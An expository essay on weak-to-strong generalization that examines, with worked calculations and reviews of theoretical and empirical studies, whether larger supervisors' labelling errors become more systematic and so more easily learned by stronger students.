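# Whether supervisors' errors turn from random to systematic as the supervisors grow stronger

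## Weak supervisors, strong students and two kinds of error

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine learning model to become more accurate than the less capable model whose labels it learns from. The less capable model is called the supervisor and the more capable one the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the phenomenon and built the standard experiment for it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The experiment models a situation people may one day face, in which they have to train AI systems on tasks whose answers they can no longer check, such as judging a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody can test this situation directly today, so the experiment uses a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the future system.

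It is surprising that the student outperforms its supervisor, because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. A student that reproduced them perfectly would be exactly as inaccurate as its supervisor, so a student that does better must not have learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. One explanation is that a very small supervisor errs more or less at random, and the student averages these errors away over thousands of examples. On this account, a larger supervisor errs less often, but its errors come with high confidence and follow patterns in the input, which the student can learn.

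### The experiment

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Take a dataset with known answers and split it in half, keeping related examples (two items about the same question, say) in the same half.
2. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using the true labels. This is the supervisor.
3. Freeze the supervisor and have it label the second half. Its predictions are the weak labels.
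4. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the student.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The split matters because a model tends to reproduce the answers it was trained on, so its labels for the first half would hide many of its errors.

Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes/no questions, and ran close variants on chess puzzles and on the human preference data behind ChatGPT. All their language models came from one family with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The study therefore includes a series of supervisors of increasing size, fine-tuned in the same way on the same task.

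The weak supervisors gave soft labels for the yes/no questions, meaning the probability of each class (for instance, 0.55 for yes and 0.45 for no), and hard labels for chess, meaning only the move the supervisor rated likeliest. The type of label affects how much damage an error can do. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the student's logit for a class is proportional to *p* − *q*, where *p* is the student's probability for that class and *q* is the label. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.55, a soft label trains the student to be nearly undecided, while a hard label trains it to give that answer a probability of 1.

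To score the student, the researchers defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it has reached the ceiling. In one of their side experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a student built on a much newer vision model. AlexNet classified 56.6% of images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the same vision model trained with true labels 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.42. A student built on a weaker vision model reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. PGR depends on the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In a series of increasingly accurate supervisors, that gap shrinks until a one-point change in accuracy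 can change PGR substantially.

The basic result is robust. EleutherAI, a group that works on open models, used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one and found positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. But the share of the gap that a student recovers varies widely. On one chat dataset, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a PGR of 0.23 for two human researchers after a week of refining known methods, and 0.97 for a team of AI agents. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents' results then vanished in production.

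PGR alone is a poor test of the hypothesis about errors. Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with supervisor size on the language datasets, and that on chess it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and above 0.4 for some larger ones. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, under which small supervisors should produce the highest PGR because their errors average out, but not decisively. A larger supervisor also writes more accurate labels and is closer in size to its student. PGR cannot separate these effects from a change in the kind of error, so one has to examine the errors themselves.

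### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose two supervisors each grade 10,000 exam answers with 80% accuracy. Supervisor A's 2,000 mistakes follow no pattern, while Supervisor B's are all correct answers that it rejected for being long. A student of B can learn the simple rule that long answers are wrong and apply it to every new exam, but A's mistakes contain no such rule to learn.

When Burns and colleagues made sets of labels with identical error rates but put the errors in different places, the students' results varied widely. Li and Cai (2026) show the same effect mathematically for linear students in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. In their small example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two imagined worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when the large part of the supervisors' error falls outside the patterns the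 student can represent, because the student then drops that part.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 supervisor–student pairs of ordinary language models on 15 tasks. Students gained more from weak-to-strong training when their mistakes beforehand had differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, so that gap accounted for much of the correlation, but not all of it.

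The small models in these experiments stand in for human supervisors, but humans are far more capable than the smallest of them, and human mistakes often have a pattern because people get tired, share misconceptions and like confident prose. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models' errors may differ in type from people's. If errors do become systematic as supervisors grow stronger, then results with tiny supervisors are too optimistic about human ones, and part of the gain from making a supervisor more accurate is lost because its remaining errors are easier to learn. If they don't, that particular reason for pessimism goes away.

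### Four meanings of "noise-like"

The question is hard partly because a "random" or "noise-like" error can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning of "noise-like" | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The error does not repeat | Retrain the supervisor with a new random seed or new data, or sample its answer again, and count how often the same item is wrong |
| The error does not follow the input | Try to predict, from features of the items, which ones the supervisor gets wrong |
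| Other supervisors do not share the error | Compare the mistakes of two supervisors and subtract the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce |
| The supervisor makes the error with low confidence | Look at the probability it gave to its wrong answers |

These four do not always measure the same thing, and some of the differences between them matter a great deal for the student.

Suppose a small supervisor learns to classify film reviews as positive or negative from a few hundred examples. In one training run, it happens to rely on length and labels short reviews negative. In the next run, with a different sample of reviews, it relies on the word "sequel". The errors hardly repeat across runs, so a retraining test would classify them as noise. But the student is trained only on the labels from one run, where the errors closely follow the input, so it could learn all of them.

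The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If some items in a dataset have the wrong "true" label, any good supervisor will appear to err on them every time it is retrained, yet the items may have nothing in common that a student could learn.

Goel and colleagues point out that two models with 50% accuracy may fail on completely different items. Each could still be consistent in how it fails, so a lack of shared errors does not show that either model errs at random. High agreement is also weak evidence that supervisors share errors. Two supervisors that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will be right together or wrong together on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

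A supervisor's confidence can also be a misleading sign of whether its errors are random or systematic. For example, a supervisor might give a probability of 0.45 to every correct answer that contains a double negative. It would have low confidence in each of these errors, but they would still be systematic. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as "typically well-calibrated", which means that stated confidence roughly matched the share of right answers, so about 70% of the predictions made at 70% confidence were correct. Because calibration is an average, it doesn't show whether the incorrect 30% have something in common.

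In some settings, a student may not inherit a supervisor's error even if that error recurs every time the supervisor is retrained. Statisticians use "bias" for the part of a model's error that survives retraining and "variance" for the part that changes from run to run. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model in which supervisor and student both fit a penalised linear regression on random features. They found that the student's error can fall faster than the supervisor's, both where bias dominates and where variance does.

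### A frozen supervisor never errs at random

Once training stops, a supervisor that outputs probabilities, or its single top choice, always gives the same label to the same question. Whether the label is wrong is therefore also fixed by the question, so none of the supervisor's errors is random in the literal sense, however small the supervisor is.

Chance affects the supervisor's training through the random seed and the choice of training examples, and a retraining test detects this randomness. Chance can also enter during labeling, if someone samples the supervisor's answers instead of taking the most likely one. In the standard setup, the student gets one dataset with one label per item, so neither kind of randomness is visible to it.

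The remaining sense of randomness is unpredictability to the student. A supervisor's errors are noise-like if a given student, with a given amount of data and training, cannot predict them from the input. Similarly, a pseudo-random number generator's output is fully determined but looks like noise to anyone who cannot work out the rule. Burns and colleagues likewise write that error structure must be considered in relation to the particular strong model. They note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly, and PGR would be zero.

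Their training curves show some of this. On the preference data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then began to drop well before it had seen the whole dataset once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, although finding that moment requires true labels. The supervisor's labels stayed the same throughout, but with more training the student learned errors it had ignored early on. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a similar course in a small theoretical model with plentiful data, where the student first corrects the supervisor's labels and can then get worse if training continues.

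Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to copy them. EleutherAI suggests a Bayesian explanation for this sort of result. On this reading, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's crude heuristics than for the true task, but pretraining has given the student a strong prior in favour of the true task, and limited data does not overturn it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which the scarcer of two resources, one of them the student's width, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out.

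A test of whether errors become more systematic as supervisors grow stronger therefore has to hold the student, the number of examples and the length of training fixed. Otherwise, an apparent change in the supervisors' errors may really be a change in what the student was able to learn.

No single study settles the question. Burns and colleagues had a suitable series of supervisors and measured how often students copied mistakes, but they list the importance of supervisor errors among their open problems. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. Two large studies measured how errors change with capability, but in models generally rather than in supervisors, and their results do not obviously agree. Goel and colleagues found, across 130 language models, that more capable models share more of their mistakes, as one would expect if the hypothesis were true. Hägele, Gema and colleagues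 (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sampled the same models' answers many times and found that larger models err more consistently on easy questions, while on the hardest questions their errors tend to become less consistent, though the trend is noisy.

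## Why a student can average out random errors but not systematic ones

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets each label wrong at random with probability 0.40, whatever the review. The student sorts reviews into kinds, such as sarcastic complaints or plain praise, and gives every review of one kind the same label. With only one labelled review of a kind, the student can do no better than copy that label, which is right 60% of the time. With 101, it can use the majority label, which is right about 98% of the time.

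Training a neural network has an effect similar to counting votes among the labels. Conflicting labels on similar inputs push the student's output in opposite directions. Most of the pushes cancel, and what remains favours the more common label.

The number of labels needed for averaging rises quickly as the labels approach coin tosses. At a flip probability of 0.45, the majority of 101 labels is right only about 84% of the time, and the student needs about 420 labels per kind to get back to 98%.

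To see where these numbers come from, write +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one, and let η be the flip probability. A single label then has an average value of (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η and a variance of 4η(1 − η). The mean of *n* independent labels has the same average value, but its standard deviation is only √(4η(1 − η)/*n*). The majority is right whenever this mean is above zero, which happens about 98% of the time if the average value is 2.05 standard deviations above zero. Solving for *n* gives

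*n* ≈ 2.05² × 4η(1 − η) / (1 − 2η)²

Near chance, 4η(1 − η) is almost 1, so the number of labels required depends almost entirely on (1 − 2η)². That factor falls from 0.04 at η = 0.40 to 0.01 at η = 0.45 and 0.0004 at η = 0.49, where the student would need about 10,500 labels per kind. So random errors near chance are harmless only if the student has a great deal of data.

A supervisor would also be 60% accurate if it were always wrong on a recognisable 40% of inputs, say every review with a double negative, and right on the rest. But 101 labels on double-negative reviews would then all be wrong in the same way, and adding more would not change the majority. The table shows how often a student that follows the majority is right, depending on how many labels it has for each kind of input.

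| Supervisor | 1 label | 5 labels | 17 labels | 101 labels | 421 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of labels flipped at random | 60% | 68% | 80% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 45% of labels flipped at random | 55% | 59% | 66% | 84% | 98% |
| Always wrong on a recognisable 40% of inputs | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always wrong on a recognisable 20% of inputs | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If larger supervisors make fewer random errors but more systematic ones, they could move from the top row of this table to the bottom one. The larger supervisor would be 20 points more accurate, but it would train a worse student than the smaller supervisor if there were more than about 17 labels per kind of input. With fewer labels, it would train a better one.

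### The right label has to be the likeliest one

Averaging works only if the supervisor gives the right label more often than any other label for each kind of input the student can distinguish. On a yes/no task, the supervisor's error rate must be below one half for every kind, which a low overall error rate doesn't guarantee.

For example, a supervisor might mislabel 55% of long reviews and 25% of short ones. If half the reviews are long, its overall error rate is 40%. A student that treats long and short reviews separately, and has plenty of labels, gets every long review wrong and every short one right. Averaging therefore leaves it with 50% accuracy, below the supervisor's 60%. A student that ignores length treats the same labels as a single pool in which 60% are right, and it labels every review correctly.

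A realistic supervisor probably has a different error rate on each kind of input. If those rates average 40% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, they exceed 50% for about 18% of kinds. No amount of data would then raise the student's accuracy much above 82%.

With more than two possible labels, the correct label can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested an extreme case in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with random labels. With 100 added, an average of 11 labels out of 101 were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits received 10. A convolutional network trained on this data classified 91% of test images correctly, compared with about 40% for a perceptron, a much simpler model.

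The amount of data the network needed fits the squared factor well. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones (22,000 in total), and 10,000 when each came with 50 (510,000 in total). The share of labels that carried information fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of 4.6. Squaring this factor predicts a 21-fold increase in total data, and the actual increase was about 23-fold.

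Rolnick and colleagues also tried biased noise. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and increasingly skewed the noise toward particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong digit appeared as often as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the right digit and the most common wrong one were nearly equally frequent.

This result later came up in an argument on an AI safety forum over whether capable models will learn human labellers' predictable errors. One participant took the experiment as evidence that they won't, because labelling ones as sevens much of the time is a very regular mistake and the network mostly ignored it. Another replied that the wrong label was never more likely than the correct one in the experiment. When the two were equally likely, by this participant's reading of the plot, accuracy dropped from near 90% to around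 50%, as it would if the network were guessing at random between two digits. The participant argued that if the wrong label became more likely, we should expect the network to learn the wrong digit.

The reply seems right. The human errors that matter most for a student are those where the labeller is usually wrong, and the experiment contains none. A third participant objected that on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accuracy declined steadily as random labels increased, even though the right label was always the most likely. But limited data would produce that decline, as the calculation for 101 labels shows.

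The experiment has a more basic limitation as a model of weak supervision. Its noise depended only on which digit an image showed and was otherwise random, whereas a frozen supervisor's errors are fully determined by the image.

### Errors that are costly to copy

A frozen supervisor involves no chance, so the averaging argument needs a substitute for it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the similarity between inputs. In its theory, every input has a set of neighbours, such as the fluent paraphrases of a review. A student that gives neighbours the same label can't copy an isolated mistake without also getting the neighbours wrong, and training penalises it for disagreeing with the supervisor's correct labels on those neighbours.

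Their central condition, called expansion, applies to every large enough set of correctly labelled inputs. The share of mislabelled inputs that have a neighbour in the set must be more than *c* times the share of correctly labelled inputs that the set contains. Suppose *c* is 0.6 and the student is right on 90% of the inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly. Then more than 54% of the mislabelled inputs have a neighbour in that 90%, and a student that gives neighbours the same label will get them right.

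For such a student, the bound on its error within a class simplifies to

student error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

where α is the supervisor's error rate in that class. If α is 0.20, *c* is 0.6 and the student disagrees with the supervisor on 10% of inputs, the student's error is at most 0.12. The theory requires α to be below one half in every class, which is a version of the likeliest-label condition.

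Lang and colleagues also give an example where a student can fail to correct its supervisor's errors. The supervisor is a crude rule that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student whose only input is which words occur can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, improves on the rule.

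In this theory, whether the student can correct the supervisor's mistakes depends on how they are arranged, and supervisor size does not appear. If a small supervisor's errors are scattered among correctly labelled paraphrases, expansion holds and the student can correct them. If a larger one gets every paraphrase of a double negative wrong, those mistakes have few correctly labelled neighbours and the student will probably keep them. The hypothesis that errors become systematic as supervisors grow stronger amounts to a claim that *c* falls with size. Testing it requires measuring *c*, which is feasible in principle because Lang and colleagues show that the expansion condition can be checked on finite data.

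### Disagreement as a measure of what the student drops

If a student improves by refusing to copy mistakes, its disagreement with the supervisor should reveal how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved in 2024 that this holds in a regression setting:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The student's error and the supervisor's error are also average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

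The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The functions that the student can represent are like a flat surface, with the supervisor's function above it. The student trains until it reaches the closest point on the surface, directly below the supervisor. If the true function is also on the surface, the supervisor, student and truth form a right-angled triangle, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is the sum of the other two squared distances.

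This requires that the student can represent the true function, that the set of functions it can learn is convex (a mixture of any two is also in the set), and that it finds the best fit to the weak labels. Training only a final linear layer satisfies the convexity requirement. A second theorem covers a student that can only approximate the true function and is trained on a finite sample, but it adds error terms. Neither theorem covers fine-tuning a whole language model with cross-entropy, as Burns and colleagues did.

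Where the assumptions hold, the misfit divided by the supervisor's error is the minimum share of that error that the student has dropped. In the example above, it is 40%. One could compute this ratio for a series of supervisors with the same student. If a larger supervisor had an error of 0.10 and a misfit of 0.01, the ratio would be 10%, which in the flat-surface picture would mean that its errors were more systematic for this student.

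Li and Cai show what goes wrong when the student can't represent the truth. For a student that projects onto a flat surface, they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student transmits and a part that it filters out:

student error = transmitted error + *A*

Here *A* is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. The gain is the filtered part minus *A*, so it can be negative. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisor outputs and student. Training on the supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. The disagreement between student and supervisor is the same in both, so telling the worlds apart requires true labels.

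Under this split, a supervisor with a squared error of 10, of which 1 is transmitted, trains a better student than a supervisor with a squared error of 4, of which 3 is transmitted. As supervisors grow, their total error normally falls. The theory does not determine how the transmitted part changes, so that has to be measured.

### Better supervisors in theory

Some theories let the supervisor's strength vary, and they don't favour the hypothesis. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) examined the weakest possible case, a supervisor whose accuracy on a yes/no task approaches 50% as the problem grows. Both models are linear classifiers on Gaussian features. Wu and Sahai deliberately chose a student that could represent the supervisor's function exactly, to exclude the easy case of independent label noise. Even so, the student's error goes to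 zero when the number of weak labels is above a threshold but not too large, while below the threshold the student does no better than chance.

The supervisor's errors here are determined by the input, but they are spread thinly over a very large number of features. The true signal is concentrated in one direction, which stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Training strengthens that direction relative to the clutter from the other features. If *r* is the ratio of signal to clutter in the student, the student's accuracy is ½ + arctan(*r*)/π, which is 75% for *r* = 1 and about 97% for *r* = 10.

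This supports half of the hypothesis, that a student can learn a great deal from a supervisor that barely beats chance. It doesn't support the other half, because the model doesn't include a supervisor whose errors become more systematic as it improves. Features that highlight the true direction more strongly make the supervisor better and also reduce the number of weak labels the student needs. However, Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its supervisor when weak labels far outnumber features.

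Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about weak supervisors. They studied two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, where the supervisor and student differ only in their number of units. The student can outperform its supervisor if its training stops early. But they also prove that the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does, and that no student can become accurate by learning from a supervisor only slightly better than chance. They prove this limit for a much broader class of models, including students with pretrained features.

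Much of the conflict with Wu and Sahai comes from how each paper measures error. Suppose the right answer is +1 and the student always outputs +0.01. The output always has the right sign, so the student's classification accuracy is 100%, but its squared error is 0.98. Wu and Sahai measure classification accuracy, while the limit that Medvedev and colleagues found applies to squared error.

The student's error is at best about the square of the supervisor's, if errors are scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived formulas for the whole course of training and confirmed that the student reaches this limit if training stops at the right time and the target function has a single level of complexity. The gain can be smaller for targets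 that mix simple and complicated parts, because each part needs a different stopping time.

| Supervisor's error | Best possible student error | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |

A stronger supervisor therefore lets the student remove a larger share of the error, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

The formulas of Oliveira and Paquette also explain why. They divide the supervisor's error into bias and variance, with the variance coming from its particular random features. By stopping early, the student avoids most of the variance, but it can't recover what supervisors of that width consistently miss. For a target with a single level of complexity, the formulas imply that a supervisor with error *L* has bias *L*² and variance *L*(1 − *L*), so bias makes up 90% of an error of 0.9 but only 10% of an error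 of 0.1. In this model, then, supervisors' errors become more like noise as the supervisors grow.

Intuitively, very narrow networks can hardly represent the target, so all networks of the same narrow width output something close to zero almost everywhere. Small language models may not fail like this, since fine-tuning on limited data can teach them different crude rules in different runs. The supervisors in this theory also train on unlimited true data, so they cannot learn a misleading shortcut from a small sample. The formulas rest on an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette checked by simulation but did not prove for these networks. Still, the theoretical model is a counterexample to the idea that smaller supervisors' errors must be more random.

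### Chess players of different strength

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of human chess games, comes closer to testing the hypothesis on real errors. The researchers trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. Each model used only games by players rated up to a set limit, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the written moves and the result, but not the ratings or the board.

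The models trained on games capped at ratings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, surpassing the players they had learned from, but the model trained on games capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating.

The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest output. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it has learned that players make it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a model can't beat the best of its experts, because its average result is the average of theirs. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always picks the likeliest move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. This helps if most blunders differ from player to player and the good move is the most popular one. In the weakest model's games against a chess engine, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001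 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity, though they call this a hypothesis. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. As evidence, they took a million games from each dataset and measured the entropy of the moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Entropy, which is higher when players choose a wider variety of moves, fell from the 1000 dataset to the 1300 dataset and again to the 1500 dataset.

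The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence for the explanation is weak. Entropy measures the variety of all moves, including good ones. Better players find the same good move more often, so entropy would fall even if their remaining mistakes were as random as a beginner's. The measurement also leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. None of the three models got much beyond a rating of 1500, which may be about the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations.

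The chess models also had the advantage of learning from many players, so the other players' moves could outweigh one player's habitual mistake. A student with a single frozen supervisor has no other source to outweigh a mistake that the supervisor habitually makes on some kind of input.

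## Testing whether the errors repeat when the supervisor is retrained or resampled

If supervisors of a given size make a systematic error, another supervisor trained at that size should repeat it, whereas random errors should mostly fall on different items. One can therefore train several supervisors at each size, count how often they get the same items wrong, and check whether the count rises with size.

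### Building a supervisor series

The models should come from one family, so that they differ in size but not in architecture or pretraining data. The researcher splits the data as in the standard experiment and counts errors on the half that the supervisors label for the student. Every supervisor has to label the same items, because models of any size tend to mislabel hard items repeatedly. Each size also needs its own learning rate, since a badly tuned model of any size can be erratic. The result is a table for each size, with one row per item and one column per training run.

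The researcher also has to decide what to change between runs.

| What changes between runs | What stays the same | What a repeated error rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed (order of examples, starting weights of any new layers) | Pretrained model and training examples | An accident of fine-tuning |
| Pretraining seed | Pretraining text and training examples | An accident of pretraining |
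| Training examples | Task and model size | A quirk of the particular examples |
| Sampled answer | The entire trained model | An unlucky draw from the model's own probabilities |

Changing only the fine-tuning seed takes little compute, but it can make errors look more systematic than they are. If a small supervisor's training sample leads it to call short reviews negative, it may do so under every seed. Only retraining it on a new sample would show that the error was an accident of the first one.

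Changing the examples can also mean testing weaker supervisors than the one that would label the student's data, because ten separate training sets cut from 20,000 reviews contain only 2,000 each. Splitting the reviews in half at random several times is a reasonable compromise.

Sampling repeatedly from one trained model measures the randomness in its sampling, not how its errors vary when it is retrained. If a supervisor gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.7, sampled labels will be wrong 30% of the time, but its top choice will always be right and its soft label will always be 0.7. Sampling variation therefore affects the labels only when they are sampled, as when the supervisor writes out its reasoning with some randomness and the student trains on the resulting answer.

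### Repeated error and variable error

For a given item, let *r* be the share of runs in which the supervisor gets it wrong. Then

*r* = *r*² + *r*(1 − *r*)

For two separate runs, *r*² is the probability that both get the item wrong, and *r*(1 − *r*) is the probability that the first gets it wrong and the second gets it right. Averaged over all items, *r*² is the squared bias and *r*(1 − *r*) is the variance. Dividing the squared bias by the overall error rate gives the repeatability, which is how often an error in one run is also an error in another.

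Even purely random errors repeat sometimes. If a supervisor is wrong 45% of the time on every item, 45% of the errors in one run will also occur in the next. This can be corrected for in the same way that statisticians correct agreement for chance:

repeatability beyond chance = (repeatability − error rate) / (1 − error rate)

The result is 0 if errors land on items at random in every run, and 1 if every run gets exactly the same items wrong.

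An example shows why the correction matters. Suppose a small supervisor is wrong 45% of the time on every item, and a large one has a 25% error rate overall. The large supervisor gets the same 20% of items wrong in every run, and the other 5 percentage points of its error are spread evenly over the remaining items.

| | Small supervisor | Large supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 45% | 25% |
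| Bias (average *r*²) | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Variance (average *r*(1 − *r*)) | 24.8% | 4.7% |
| Repeatability | 45% | 81% |
| Repeatability beyond chance | 0 | 0.75 |
| Items wrong in more than half of all runs, given unlimited runs | 0% | 20% |

The two supervisors have almost the same bias even though the small one has no habitual mistakes, so comparing raw bias would not reveal the difference between them.

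The test in the last row of the table needs many runs, although it looks simpler. With ten runs, the small supervisor gets about 26% of items wrong six or more times by chance. A researcher who counted those items as systematic errors would report 26% for the small supervisor and 20% for the large one, which reverses the true order. With fifty runs, the small supervisor would still get about 20% of items wrong in most runs, and reducing that to below 1% would take about 540 runs.

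Counting pairs of runs avoids this problem, because the share of pairs in which both runs get an item wrong is an unbiased estimate of *r*², even with only one pair. With two runs and 10,000 items, the small supervisor's estimated bias would be 20.3%, give or take 0.4 points. Two runs are enough to estimate how much of the error repeats, but not to identify which items are systematically wrong.

Theory gives some reason to think that students remove the variable part of a supervisor's error. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, treat both the supervisor and the student as outcomes of random training runs. In their ideal case, the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. With squared error, the student then keeps the supervisor's entire bias, and its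 gain can't exceed the supervisor's variance. In an example with ridge regression, a penalised form of linear regression, they prove that a sufficiently large student approaches this ideal case.

But students don't always behave this way. They can also improve where bias dominates, as in the random-feature model of Wu, Chen and colleagues, and they can learn errors that would vanish on retraining. The students of Burns and colleagues often overfitted a weak model's errors, but not random label flips at the same error rate. Li and Cai prove that, for a linear student, the overlap between every pair of supervisors' errors generally doesn't determine the student's error, which could be as low as with perfect labels or higher than that by the supervisor's full error. A repeatability test can show that supervisors of a given size repeat an error across training runs, but not that a student will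 learn it.

### What happened when researchers retrained models

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reported experiments in which both bias and variance fell as networks became wider. This challenged the older textbook view that larger models have less bias and more variance.

In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) found a more complicated pattern, in which bias fell steadily as networks grew wider, while variance first rose and then fell. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at widths from an eighth of the usual value to four times it. At each width, they randomly split the 50,000 training images in half three times and trained a network on each half. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, datasets and loss functions.

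The trend in supervisors' errors may therefore depend on which model sizes are compared. While variance rises and bias falls, a shrinking share of the error repeats, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Once both are falling, the share can move either way, depending on which falls faster. A series that covers only a few sizes could easily miss the point where variance starts to fall. However, these networks were trained from scratch, whereas supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments usually start from pretrained models.

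Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on images unlike those in the training data. Most of the resulting drop in accuracy came from higher bias, and variance rose relatively little. A supervisor may therefore repeat more of its errors on unfamiliar material than a test on familiar items would suggest.

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained the closest thing to a series of retrained supervisors. They used BERT, an early pretrained language model, in five sizes from Mini (4 layers) to Large (24 layers). For each size, they pretrained 10 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 5 times per task, which gave 50 models per size and task. One task was MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

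Individual predictions were far less stable than overall accuracy. Two Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had accuracies within 0.1 points, but they disagreed on about 8% of items. Comparing one small model with one large model would mostly pick up this noise.

Zhong and colleagues split each model size's error on MNLI into bias, variance from pretraining, and variance from fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

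| Model | Error rate | Bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Repeatability | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 20.3% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 79% | 0.72 |
| Small | 23.2% | 17.9% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 77% | 0.70 |
| Medium | 21.1% | 15.7% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 74% | 0.68 |
| Base | 18.7% | 13.4% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 72% | 0.65 |
| Large | 16.1% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 69% | 0.63 |

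Repeatability falls at every step, with or without the correction for chance, so the larger models' errors were somewhat less systematic on this task. The smallest model's errors are also far from random, since about four in five would recur in another run.

Mislabelled items probably don't explain the decline in repeatability. They can pass for repeated errors, and they make up a larger share of the error when a model makes few real mistakes, so they should make larger models look more systematic. Zhong and colleagues checked ordinary MNLI items by hand and judged about 5% of the labels wrong. If every model gave the true answer on those items in every run, the corrected repeatability, before adjusting for chance, would be 74% for Mini and 55% for Large, an even steeper decline.

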